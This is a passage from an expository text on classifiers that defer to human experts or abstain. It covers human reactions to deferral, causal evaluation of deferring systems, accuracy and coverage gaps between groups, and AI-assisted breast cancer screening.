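People can change their answers in reaction to the system, as when a doctor adds two to every estimate because the hospital subtracts two. Records of experts' answers rarely capture such reactions. Developers usually estimate a person's accuracy from answers given before any deferral, and assume the person will be equally accurate on the deferred cases.

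The simplest reason for this to fail is that the deferred cases are harder. In the earlier clinic example, the radiologist would be right on 91.6% of all films but only 70% of the hard ones, which the system defers. A rejector that estimates accuracy separately for each kind of film still makes the right decision, because the radiologist reads each kind as well as before. Only systems and managers that rely on the overall average are misled.

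Other mechanisms can change the answer a person gives to the same film, so that even the separate estimates are wrong. One is a change in the share of films that show disease. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in diseased lungs as in healthy ones. If 1% of all screened people have the disease, someone with the shadow has a 9% chance of having it. If 20% of the people whose films the system defers have the disease, that chance is 71%. A radiologist who keeps the habits of ordinary screening will tend to miss disease among the deferred films, while one who adjusts will no longer match the old record.

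People who know the machine was unsure may concentrate harder, or may treat the deferral itself as a sign of disease. Fatigue could rise or fall, since the radiologist reads fewer films but gets no easy ones in between. The effects of lost practice would take longer to appear. A radiologist who used to read 5,000 films a year reads 1,000 once a classifier takes 80% of them, and seldom sees a plainly normal lung for comparison. Even small changes in the radiologist's accuracy matter when the classifier is nearly as accurate on the deferred films. In the original X-ray example, the radiologist was right on 13 of the 20 uncertain films and the classifier on 12, so one more mistake by the radiologist would cancel the benefit of deferring.

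### What people are told about a deferral

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether the message that comes with a deferred case changes people's answers. The task was to decide whether a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. They recruited 198 people online, gave them some training, and showed each person 80 photographs that a model had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

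The table shows the participants' accuracy. The paper gives exact figures for the two conditions without a prediction, and its averages imply the other two.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told of the deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told of the deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants did better when they were told that the model had deferred, but worse when they were shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult, but this remains a guess because they did not record how long people took.

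Showing people only the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right, but lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on those it got wrong. The gain was smaller because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure of their own answer.

Given these two effects, showing the prediction would help if the model were right on more than about 63% of the deferred photographs. It was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred photographs, so the harm in practice would be about 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 in the experiment.

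The experiment also shows that past records can greatly overstate how accurate people will be on deferred cases. Individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time across all photographs, and the developers used such records to choose which 1% of photographs to defer. When participants saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the deferred photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Weighting these figures by how often the model is right on deferred photographs gives an accuracy of about 60%, barely above the model's own 57.7%. At that accuracy, deferring 1% of photographs would raise system accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points. The different mix of photographs can't account for the whole drop from 96.1%, because the participants, unlike the volunteers, were new recruits.

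Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same messages to work everywhere. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. Both did better when told that the model had deferred, but the effects otherwise combined somewhat differently.

### Who should do the delegating

Bondi's system chose a range of model scores and deferred the photographs that fell within it, without estimating which individual photographs people would find easy. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used a model that estimated this for each image by comparing its own confidence with a person's expected confidence. The images came from a set of 1,200 photographs in 16 classes, such as airplanes and bears, and had been distorted to make them harder to recognise.

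The experiment split its 196 participants into three groups. One group classified randomly chosen images. The other two classified images that the model had delegated, and only one of these groups knew about the delegation. People were more accurate on the delegated images than on random ones, and were more satisfied with the task. Human and model together reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. Knowing about the delegation made no detectable difference to accuracy or satisfaction.

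Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task. But they randomised the images rather than the belief. People who receive images they can recognise will probably both score better and feel more capable, so the choice of images could explain both results by itself. That would also explain the contrast with Bondi's experiment, where participants found the deferred images very hard. A person's accuracy on deferred cases can therefore be higher or lower than their past accuracy, depending on how the rejector chooses those cases.

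Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared letting people pass photographs to an AI with having the AI pass photographs to people. Their two main studies had 902 participants in total and used 100 ordinary photographs, each with ten possible labels. The AI, an image classifier, was more accurate than people. People and the AI together beat the AI alone only when the AI delegated, and this worked even with participants who were poor at the task. For example, if the AI is right on 30% of the images it passes on, a person who is right on half of them still raises overall accuracy.

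*Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a summary of this line of research, reports that people who could delegate images to an AI were more accurate than when they worked alone, but no more accurate than the AI alone. Participants seemed to value the AI's help, and they consistently followed the rule when researchers taught them to keep the images they were sure about and delegate the rest, so dislike of algorithms does not explain the result. The rule improved their results only slightly, because they misjudged which images they would get wrong. Fügener and colleagues call this missing skill metaknowledge.

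An invented example shows how much metaknowledge the rule requires. Suppose a person would be right on 70 of 100 images and the AI on 80, including 22 of the 30 that the person would get wrong. If the person delegated exactly those 30, the total would be 92. If only half of the 30 delegated images were ones the person would get wrong, the person would keep 55 right answers and the AI would add about 23, for a total of about 78, compared with 80 for the AI alone. To beat the AI by delegating 30 images, the person has to include at least 17 of their 30 mistakes.

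A classifier's confidence can also be inaccurate, but a developer can measure and correct it on thousands of labelled cases. Training people to judge their own ability may be harder. Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved this metaknowledge, and other work suggesting that experts may have less of it than novices.

### Evidence from studies of advice

The largest body of evidence on people working with AI concerns advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are expressed as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

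| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better party alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks, against the better party | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks, against the better party | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone, against the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone, against people | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

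On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Only in creation tasks, such as writing text, did the pair do better on average than both, and with 34 results that gain could be due to chance. The difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

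Results vary widely around these averages, and the averages are of little use for judging deferral because in over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. That person could overrule the AI even on cases where it was nearly always right. Three experiments with known accuracies show how this differs from deferral.

| Task | Design | People alone | AI alone | Together |
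|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | advice | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | advice | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Distorted photographs (Hemmer and colleagues) | deferral | 67% | 75% | 84% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. With the hotel reviews, people followed the AI often enough to improve but not often enough to match it. Hemmer's participants didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, and the combination outperformed the AI alone, even though the AI alone was better than the people alone.

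Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Of these, only Hemmer's deferred whole cases. In another, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients, which raised accuracy from 87% for the AI alone to 93%. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI, and the edited summaries were worse than those people wrote themselves. We therefore can't tell from the meta-analysis whether deferral generally outperforms the better of the human and the AI working alone.

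It also predates current models. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, the pattern in the table suggests that people who get AI advice will more often do worse than the AI alone. However, the average effect rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, although the later figure is not clearly different from zero.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) looks at people delegating open-ended work to AI agents that could edit text, choose images and send messages to their human partners. The paper argues that such delegation increases both the benefits and the drawbacks of AI, including more uniform work and mistakes on tasks the AI handles badly. Delegating to an AI also has fewer social downsides than delegating to a colleague, so people may do it more readily.

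Before participants started work, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measured how comfortable they were with delegating to AI. Those who were more comfortable were later more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with their use of AI (0.53), but their output was not significantly more complete or more valid. The paper's significance levels imply only about 20 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate link with quality. The result is consistent with Fügener's finding that willingness to delegate is not the same as skill at it. Both newer studies concern work that people pass to an AI, so they don't show how people decide cases that an AI passes to them.

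### When complementarity is possible

Fügener and colleagues list three conditions for two parties together to outperform the better one alone. Each must know something the other doesn't, the party that delegates must recognise which cases this applies to, and it must act on that knowledge. A deferral system achieves complementarity when it beats both the classifier alone and the person alone. It beats the classifier exactly when the person is more accurate on the deferred cases, and it beats the person exactly when the classifier is more accurate on the cases it keeps.

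Suppose two hospitals each have a classifier that is right on 90 of 100 films and a radiologist who is right on 80.

| Hospital | Both right | Only classifier right | Only radiologist right | Both wrong | Perfect choice on every film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| South | 74 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 96 |

At North, complementarity is impossible. The radiologist is wrong on every film the classifier gets wrong, so even with a perfect rejector, the system couldn't get more than 90 right. Better training losses or messages to the radiologist wouldn't change this. The hospital would need a radiologist with different strengths, or extra information such as earlier films.

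At South, deferring could improve the result on six films, but the rejector has to find them. Suppose it can only tell 50 routine films from 50 difficult ones. The classifier is right on 49 of the routine films and 41 of the difficult ones, while the radiologist is right on 46 and 34. Deferring either group lowers accuracy, so the best total is still 90 correct. If a new feature let the rejector identify ten films on which the radiologist is right nine times and the classifier four, deferring those ten would raise the total to 95.

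That figure holds only if the radiologist still gets nine of the ten right after the hospital starts deferring them. If the radiologist gets only four right, the gain disappears. South can only find out whether this happens by measuring accuracy while the system is in use.

### Measuring the effect of a working system

The films a classifier defers to a radiologist are usually harder than the ones it keeps, so a hospital can't judge deferral by comparing the radiologist's accuracy on the first group with the classifier's on the second. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask what would have happened to the same case without it.

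This is easy to answer if the classifier can also run on the deferred films without anyone seeing the output. The effect on deferred cases is then

$$\tau_D = P(h \text{ right} \mid \text{deferred}) - P(f \text{ right} \mid \text{deferred}),$$

and the system's gain over the classifier alone is $\tau_D$ times the share of cases deferred. In the original X-ray example, $\tau_D$ is 13/20 − 12/20, or 5 points, and the system gains 1 point because it defers a fifth of the films. On a set of social-media posts labelled for hate speech, Palomba and colleagues found an effect of 29.5 points when the system deferred the top 10% of posts, which is a gain of about 3 points overall. On galaxy photographs, deferring more than 30% of cases made accuracy worse.

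The problem is harder when the hospital sees only one party's answer on each case. It may not have the classifier's output for deferred films, or it may want to know how the radiologist would have done on films the classifier kept.

Random assignment solves this in principle. The hospital takes a group of similar films, randomly assigns each one to the classifier or the radiologist, and compares their accuracy. Detecting a difference between 85% and 90% at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 680 films assigned to each. If some kinds of film are less likely to go to the radiologist, the analysis has to give more weight to the ones that do, so a film that had a 5% chance of being sent counts as 20 films.

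Palomba and colleagues consider random deferral impractical or unethical, since it would sometimes deny a patient the reader who is likelier to be right. The ethical objection is weaker if the hospital randomises only films on which the two seem equally good. Their own method, regression discontinuity, needs no randomisation at all. Films just above and just below the deferral threshold should be almost alike, except that the radiologist decides the former and the classifier the latter. Let $K$ be the score that determines deferral, $\kappa$ the threshold, and $T$ equal 1 if the system's answer is right and 0 if not. The effect at the threshold is the jump in accuracy:

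$$\tau_{RD} = \lim_{k \downarrow \kappa} E[T \mid K=k] - \lim_{k \uparrow \kappa} E[T \mid K=k].$$

Suppose a hospital defers a film to a radiologist when the classifier's uncertainty is above a threshold. If the classifier is right on 70% of films just below the threshold and the radiologist is right on 78% just above it, deferring raises accuracy there by 8 percentage points, and the hospital should lower the threshold to defer more films. With no fee for the radiologist's time, the best threshold is one where this gain is zero. With a fee, the gain should equal the fee, expressed in percentage points of accuracy. The estimate applies only to films near the threshold, so it can't show whether deferring the hardest films helps.

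The method assumes that each party's expected accuracy changes smoothly around the threshold. Palomba and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if experts put extra effort into deferred cases, the behaviour Bondi and colleagues suspected. The jump then still measures the new system's effect on borderline films compared with the classifier, but not compared with the hospital's old practice, in which the radiologist read every film with ordinary effort.

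The comparison also fails if staff can influence the score, for example by retaking a borderline film until the system defers it. Warning signs would include a cluster of scores just above the threshold, or a jump at the threshold in something that deferral can't affect, such as patients' ages.

Sample size is another obstacle. On four real datasets, most of the estimated jumps were not statistically significant. The chest X-ray set had about 4,400 images. A fifth of these were used for testing, and only those near the threshold contribute much to the estimates. The human answers in these datasets also came from ordinary labelling, so the experiments could not detect any change in behaviour caused by deferral.

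Comparing individual films assumes that deferring one film does not affect the answer on another, but a radiologist who is tired after 50 hard films may do worse on the next. To measure fatigue, a hospital could switch the system on or off at random for whole shifts. To measure loss of practice, it would have to assign whole clinics to work with or without the system for months, then ask the radiologists in both groups to read the same set of films without it.

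## Accuracy and coverage gaps between groups

Overall accuracy can rise even as accuracy for one group falls. In an invented example, a classifier receives 900 cases from group A and 100 from group B, and abstains on the 300 with the lowest confidence.

| Group | Right / wrong on all cases | Accuracy | Right / wrong after abstaining | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 / 90 | 90% | 620 / 30 | 95.4% | 72% |
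| B | 60 / 40 | 60% | 25 / 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 870 / 130 | 87% | 645 / 55 | 92.1% | 70% |

Abstaining raises a group's accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the group's errors than of its right answers. In group A it removes 67% of the errors and 23% of the right answers, but in group B it removes 38% of the errors and 58% of the right answers, so group B's accuracy falls. An operator who checks only the overall selective risk sees it fall from 13% to 7.9% and misses the drop in group B's accuracy.

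### Five datasets with a misleading clue

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, looked for this effect on five datasets where classifiers were known to rely on misleading clues. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. Each group in the study combines a label with a clue, such as "fluid, no tube". The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the classifier classifies every case.

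| Dataset | Examples | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | hair colour | gender | falls |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photographs | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | fluid around the lung | tube or other support device | mixed |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | toxicity | mention of Christianity | mixed |
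| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | how one sentence bears on another | negation words | rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, more confident predictions for the worst group were more likely to be wrong. On three others, the worst group's accuracy rose at some coverages and fell at others. On MultiNLI, cutting average coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 percentage points to 20. These results use softmax response as the confidence score; results with Monte Carlo dropout were similar.

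To judge whether abstention favoured some groups, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, it keeps as many right and wrong predictions as the real system, but picks them at random from all the classifier's right and wrong predictions, respectively. In the invented example, group B would get on average about 645 × 60/870 = 44 of the right predictions and 55 × 40/130 = 17 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 72% instead of 50%. The real systems also did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. Nobody could deploy the reference, because it requires the true labels.

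Jones and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with spurious correlations, so their study shows how badly abstention can harm a group but not how common the problem is.

### Why confident errors matter

The margin of a prediction is its confidence if the prediction is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For two labels, Jones and colleagues define confidence as half the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen label, so a coin toss has confidence zero. Let $F(t)$ be the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most $t$. At a threshold $\tau$, the system answers correctly when the margin is at least $\tau$ and wrongly when it is at most $-\tau$. The group's selective accuracy is therefore

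$$A_F(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

If $f$ is the density of the margins, a small increase in the threshold raises accuracy when

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} > \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}.$$

The left side is the rate at which the remaining errors drop out, and the right side is the corresponding rate for the remaining correct answers.

Jones and colleagues prove a theorem for margin distributions that are symmetric around their mean and "left-log-concave", meaning that the log of the cumulative distribution function $F$ is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions satisfy both conditions. Under these conditions, as the threshold rises, a group's accuracy never falls if it is at least 50% at full coverage, and never rises if it starts below 50%. This is because log-concavity makes $f/F$, where $f$ is the density, larger further out in the left tail. When most predictions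 are right, the errors lie further out in their tail than the right answers do in theirs, so the errors drop out faster. The opposite happens when most predictions are wrong.

If the margins of two groups follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 1 and −0.25, their accuracies at full coverage are 84% and 40%. At a threshold of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, their accuracies are 96% and 32%.

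The theorem fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy starts below 50%. It can't explain group B in the invented example, whose accuracy starts at 60% and still falls, so B's margins must break at least one of the two conditions. Jones and colleagues found a similar case, which the theory does not yet cover, on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The worst groups there started above 50%, but their margins were skewed left, towards confident errors, and their accuracy rose at first and then fell.

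A second result shows how hard it is to keep up with the group-agnostic reference. If the worst group's accuracy is above 50%, matching or beating the reference at every threshold requires

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{1-A_{\text{others}}}{1-A_{\text{worst}}},$$

where the accuracies are those at full coverage. In the example, the right side is 0.10/0.40 = 1/4, so the first abstentions would have to fall on group B at four or more times the rate in group A. Stopping abstention from widening the accuracy gap can therefore require a wider coverage gap.

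### What the remedies need to know

The most direct remedy is to make the classifier similarly accurate on every group before it abstains at all. Group-robust training, known as group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest one:

$$\max_g E[\ell \mid g].$$

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) requires group labels for every training case but not for new cases. When Jones and colleagues trained classifiers with group DRO, the worst group's accuracy consistently improved as coverage fell. It improved at about the same rate as the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

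Group-robust training can make the classifier worse overall. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary training on four medical image datasets. The comparison used a score that averages performance over all coverages and penalises gaps between groups. Group-robust training scored higher on skin images but lower on the other three datasets, including mammograms, where it scored 80.5 and ordinary training scored 84.2. A less accurate classifier also has to abstain more often to meet the same limit on selective risk.

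Another approach constrains what the classifier learns. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, use a condition called sufficiency. If $\Phi(X)$ is the classifier's internal summary of a case and $D$ is the person's group, the condition is

$$Y \perp D \mid \Phi(X).$$

Under this condition, the group adds no information about the label once the summary is known. A 90% probability computed from the summary therefore holds in every group. Raising the threshold removes the cases with the lowest probability of being right, so accuracy can't fall in any group. The classifier in the invented example violates the condition because it would have been right on 70% of the group B cases it rejected but was right on only 50% of those it kept.

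Lee and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that pushes the classifier towards sufficiency, and tested it on four datasets, including CelebA and CheXpert. Like group-robust training, this requires group labels for the training cases. In *Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to predicting numbers and explicitly required every group's error to fall as coverage falls. Neither guarantee makes the groups equally accurate. As coverage falls, one group's accuracy could rise from 60% to 61% while another's rises from 90% to 99%.

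An operator could instead set a separate risk limit for each group, which requires knowing each new person's group. This can leave one group with no coverage. If no threshold gets group B above 60% accuracy, a 10% risk limit for each group allows the system to answer all 900 cases from A and none from B. Overall coverage would still rise from the original 70% to 90%.

Abstention can also make some fairness criteria achievable. Equalised odds, for example, requires equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier can't always satisfy such criteria if it has to decide every case.

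### Abstaining because a prediction looks unfair

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents IFAC, a system that abstains when it suspects a prediction is unfair as well as when it is uncertain. IFAC first searches for rules such as "black women in their thirties who work in management get a prediction of low income", where people with the same age and occupation but a different race or sex usually get the opposite prediction. If a new case matches a rule, IFAC compares the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, with the ten most similar people outside it. It treats the prediction as unfair if the share with a high income is more than 30 percentage points higher among the ten from the reference group.

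IFAC then combines this check with the classifier's confidence:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction looks fair | keep it | abstain |
| Prediction looks unfair | abstain | reverse it |

The confidence thresholds differ between the two rows and depend on how many abstentions the operator allows. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 120 predictions look unfair, and the coverage target is 80%, which allows 200 abstentions. If fairness has full priority, IFAC abstains on all 120 and uses the other 80 abstentions for uncertain cases. If the operator reserves only a quarter of the abstentions for fairness, IFAC abstains on 50 of the 120 and reverses the other 70.

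Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on real income and reoffending data at 80% coverage. On income, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) was right on 78% of all cases. Abstaining on uncertainty alone raised accuracy to 83% of the cases it decided, while IFAC reached 80%. The largest difference in false-negative rates between groups was 0.4 with uncertainty alone and 0.2 with IFAC. Abstaining on uncertainty alone widened the gap because it reduced these errors only for white men. On reoffending, IFAC matched the accuracy of abstaining on uncertainty alone but narrowed the gaps less than it did on income.

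The system needs each person's race or sex when it makes the decision. Its advantage is that a reviewer can see why it abstained. In one example, many of the similar white men had more education and longer working hours, so a reviewer might accept the prediction of low income. In another, they had the same education and hours, which makes the prediction much harder to defend. But Lenders and colleagues did not test whether reviewers use these explanations well, and the gaps they report cover only the cases the system answered.

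### Who waits and who gets a person

Unequal coverage can harm people even if every answer is right. In the original example, 28% of group A and 50% of group B have to wait for review. If review takes two days, the average delay is about 13 hours for group A and 24 hours for group B.

People who wait for a reviewer may or may not get a better decision, depending on who reviews their case. The next table shows the accuracy of final decisions if reviewers decide all 300 cases on which the classifier abstained.

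| Reviewers' accuracy on these cases | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides everything | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 90% in both groups | 93.9% | 70% | 23.9 points |
| 90% in A, 60% in B | 93.9% | 55% | 38.9 points |

When reviewers are equally accurate on both groups, group B gains more than group A and the accuracy gap in final decisions narrows, even though the gap on cases the classifier answers itself grows from 30 points to 45. But more human review leaves group B worse off if the reviewers are less accurate on that group.

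In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine this problem under UK law. In the systems they consider, a person makes every decision but doesn't see the model's uncertain predictions. A loan applicant from a group with little lending history is then more likely to get a slower decision that depends on the individual loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this is a disadvantage under the Equality Act 2010, even if the same confidence threshold applies to everyone. It could be indirect discrimination unless the lender shows that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing errors. Less harmful options, including recalibration and group-specific thresholds, would make that harder to show.

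Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer to show the uncertain prediction with a warning, but they leave open whether this improves decisions. The experiment by Bondi and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it does, since participants did worse on deferred photographs when they saw the model's prediction. Sargeant and colleagues also cite evidence that most of lenders' decisions to overrule a model are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. A warning could lead lenders to overrule the model in this way more often.

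On one view, the judge's unaided decision is the normal procedure in criminal sentencing, and any algorithm has to improve on it. When the model withholds a prediction, the defendant gets that unaided decision, which may be better or worse than one made with the model's help.

### Fairness when the system defers

Madras and colleagues added a fairness penalty to their deferral loss, based on the decisions of the whole system:

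$$\mathcal D = \tfrac12\left(|\Delta_{\text{FPR}}| + |\Delta_{\text{FNR}}|\right),$$

where the two terms are the differences between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates. If the expert is biased against a group, deferring that group's cases raises the penalty. The rejector can then keep more of them for the classifier.

Madras and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS data, where the protected attribute was race, and on health insurance records, where it was age. They again simulated the experts. One was accurate but not trained to be fair, and another was a network they had rewarded for treating the groups differently. In both cases, the deferring system achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a system with a plain reject option. With the biased expert, it deferred cases from the two groups at different rates to offset the bias.

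Madras and colleagues made one expert unreliable on younger defendants and another unreliable on men in the health data. In each case, the system deferred fewer cases from the group on which the expert was unreliable and more of the others. They also measured the lowest accuracy among four subgroups, such as those formed by race and age, and found that the most accurate deferring systems also had the highest accuracy in their worst subgroup. The experts' biases were fixed, and the system had plentiful data from which to learn them. Learning the biases of a real judge or doctor may be much harder.

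Without a fairness penalty, deferring to an expert can widen the gap between groups even if the expert treats them alike. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with a system that labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. Their synthetic expert gave the correct label with 90% probability, whether or not a tweet was in African-American English, and otherwise picked a label at random. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged, was higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 for the system that deferred by comparing the classifier's confidence with the expert's.

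An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 45 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 22 of 100 in the other dialect, a gap of 23 points. It is confident about all 45 but unsure about 20 of the 22, so it defers those 20 to an expert, who wrongly flags one. Because the expert corrects errors only in the other dialect, the system now wrongly flags 45 tweets in African-American English and 3 in the other dialect, a gap of 42 points.

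Deferral can also make a system less biased than its classifier. When Mozannar and Sontag made the synthetic expert less accurate on tweets that weren't in African-American English, the system's gap was 0.151, smaller than the classifier's but larger than the expert's 0.084. Their jointly trained system was not significantly less biased than the confidence-based one. An operator therefore can't tell how fair a system is from how fair its classifier and expert are separately.

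Later studies use real medical data but provide little evidence about real clinicians. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each patient group and a network that chooses among these models and a clinician, or combines their answers. The system needs group labels only during training. On chest X-rays, with patients grouped as white or non-white, its gap-penalised score was 92.2, compared with 90.8 for their adaptation of the Madras method. The clinicians were simulated. Their errors were random and, on three of the four datasets, they were equally accurate in both groups, so the experiment leaves out the bias that Madras and colleagues worried about.

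Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, studied gaps between labels instead of demographic groups. In their chest X-ray data, the rarer label made up only 3.2% of the training images. Three deferral methods, each set to defer about 10% of all images, deferred 38% to 48% of the images with that label. Such differences can produce unequal coverage between groups if a disease is more common in one of them. For example, a system that defers 45% of images with the disease and 8% of those without it would defer about 15% of images from a group in which 20% of people have the disease, but about 9% from a group in which 2% do.

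Such one-sided deferral may also affect the people who review the cases. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 participants each classify 150 galaxy images that a system had deferred. Participants whose images mostly belonged to one class were less accurate on that class than participants who saw a balanced set, whichever class was more common. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt correct answers after seeing the same class many times in a row, though this explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. The participants weren't doctors, but if radiologists react the same way, they would miss more disease when most of the films they receive show it.

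## Deferral in medical screening

Breast cancer screening has provided the largest tests of deferral on real patients. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. According to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026), more than 99% of screening exams show no cancer, so a system that labelled every exam "normal" would be over 99% accurate but miss every cancer. The studies therefore report how many cancers screening detects, how many women it recalls, and sometimes how many interval cancers occur, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round.

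### Two thresholds in a simulation

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed a scheme called decision referral. The AI labels the exams it is confident about, using the two-threshold rule from the first X-ray example, and a radiologist reads the rest without seeing the AI's score. In the main configuration, the researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of normal exams scored below it.

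The researchers simulated this with past exams from the German screening programme. When the AI was confident, they used its label, and for the rest they used one radiologist's original decision. The table gives results for two screening sites whose exams the developers had not used in training.

| Who decides | Exams cleared by the AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
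| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, 95% and 99% thresholds | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, 97% and 98% thresholds | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, 99% and 95% thresholds | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader clears. The AI alone did worse than a radiologist on both measures, but decision referral, which combines the two, did better than either in its main configuration. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have a detectable cancer. One radiologist would find about 52 cancers and raise 656 false alarms. Decision referral would find about 54 and raise 567 false alarms, and a consensus meeting would then check the alarms.

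These sensitivities are relative to what two radiologists found together, because the data contained only cancers detected at screening. The AI could be credited with detecting a cancer that one reader missed and the other caught, but not one that both missed. Sensitivity is very different with longer follow-up. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which followed British women for 39 months, the first reader's sensitivity was only 43.7%, compared with 54.1% for Google's AI.

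The simulation also assumed that radiologists would read the referred exams as well as they had read them when mixed with all the others. That is more plausible here than in a scheme that removes only normal exams, because the AI also removes the most suspicious ones. According to Leibig and colleagues, cancer was about as common among the referred exams as among all exams. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

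### PRAIM: radiologists keep the last word

Vara's system then went into use at 12 German screening sites, but with less authority than in the simulation. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes this study, called PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women, 260,739 of them screened with AI support. The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. For the 1.5% of exams it rated most suspicious, it showed an alert only after a radiologist called the exam normal, prompting the radiologist to reconsider.

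With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The alerts appeared on 2,233 exams, and radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

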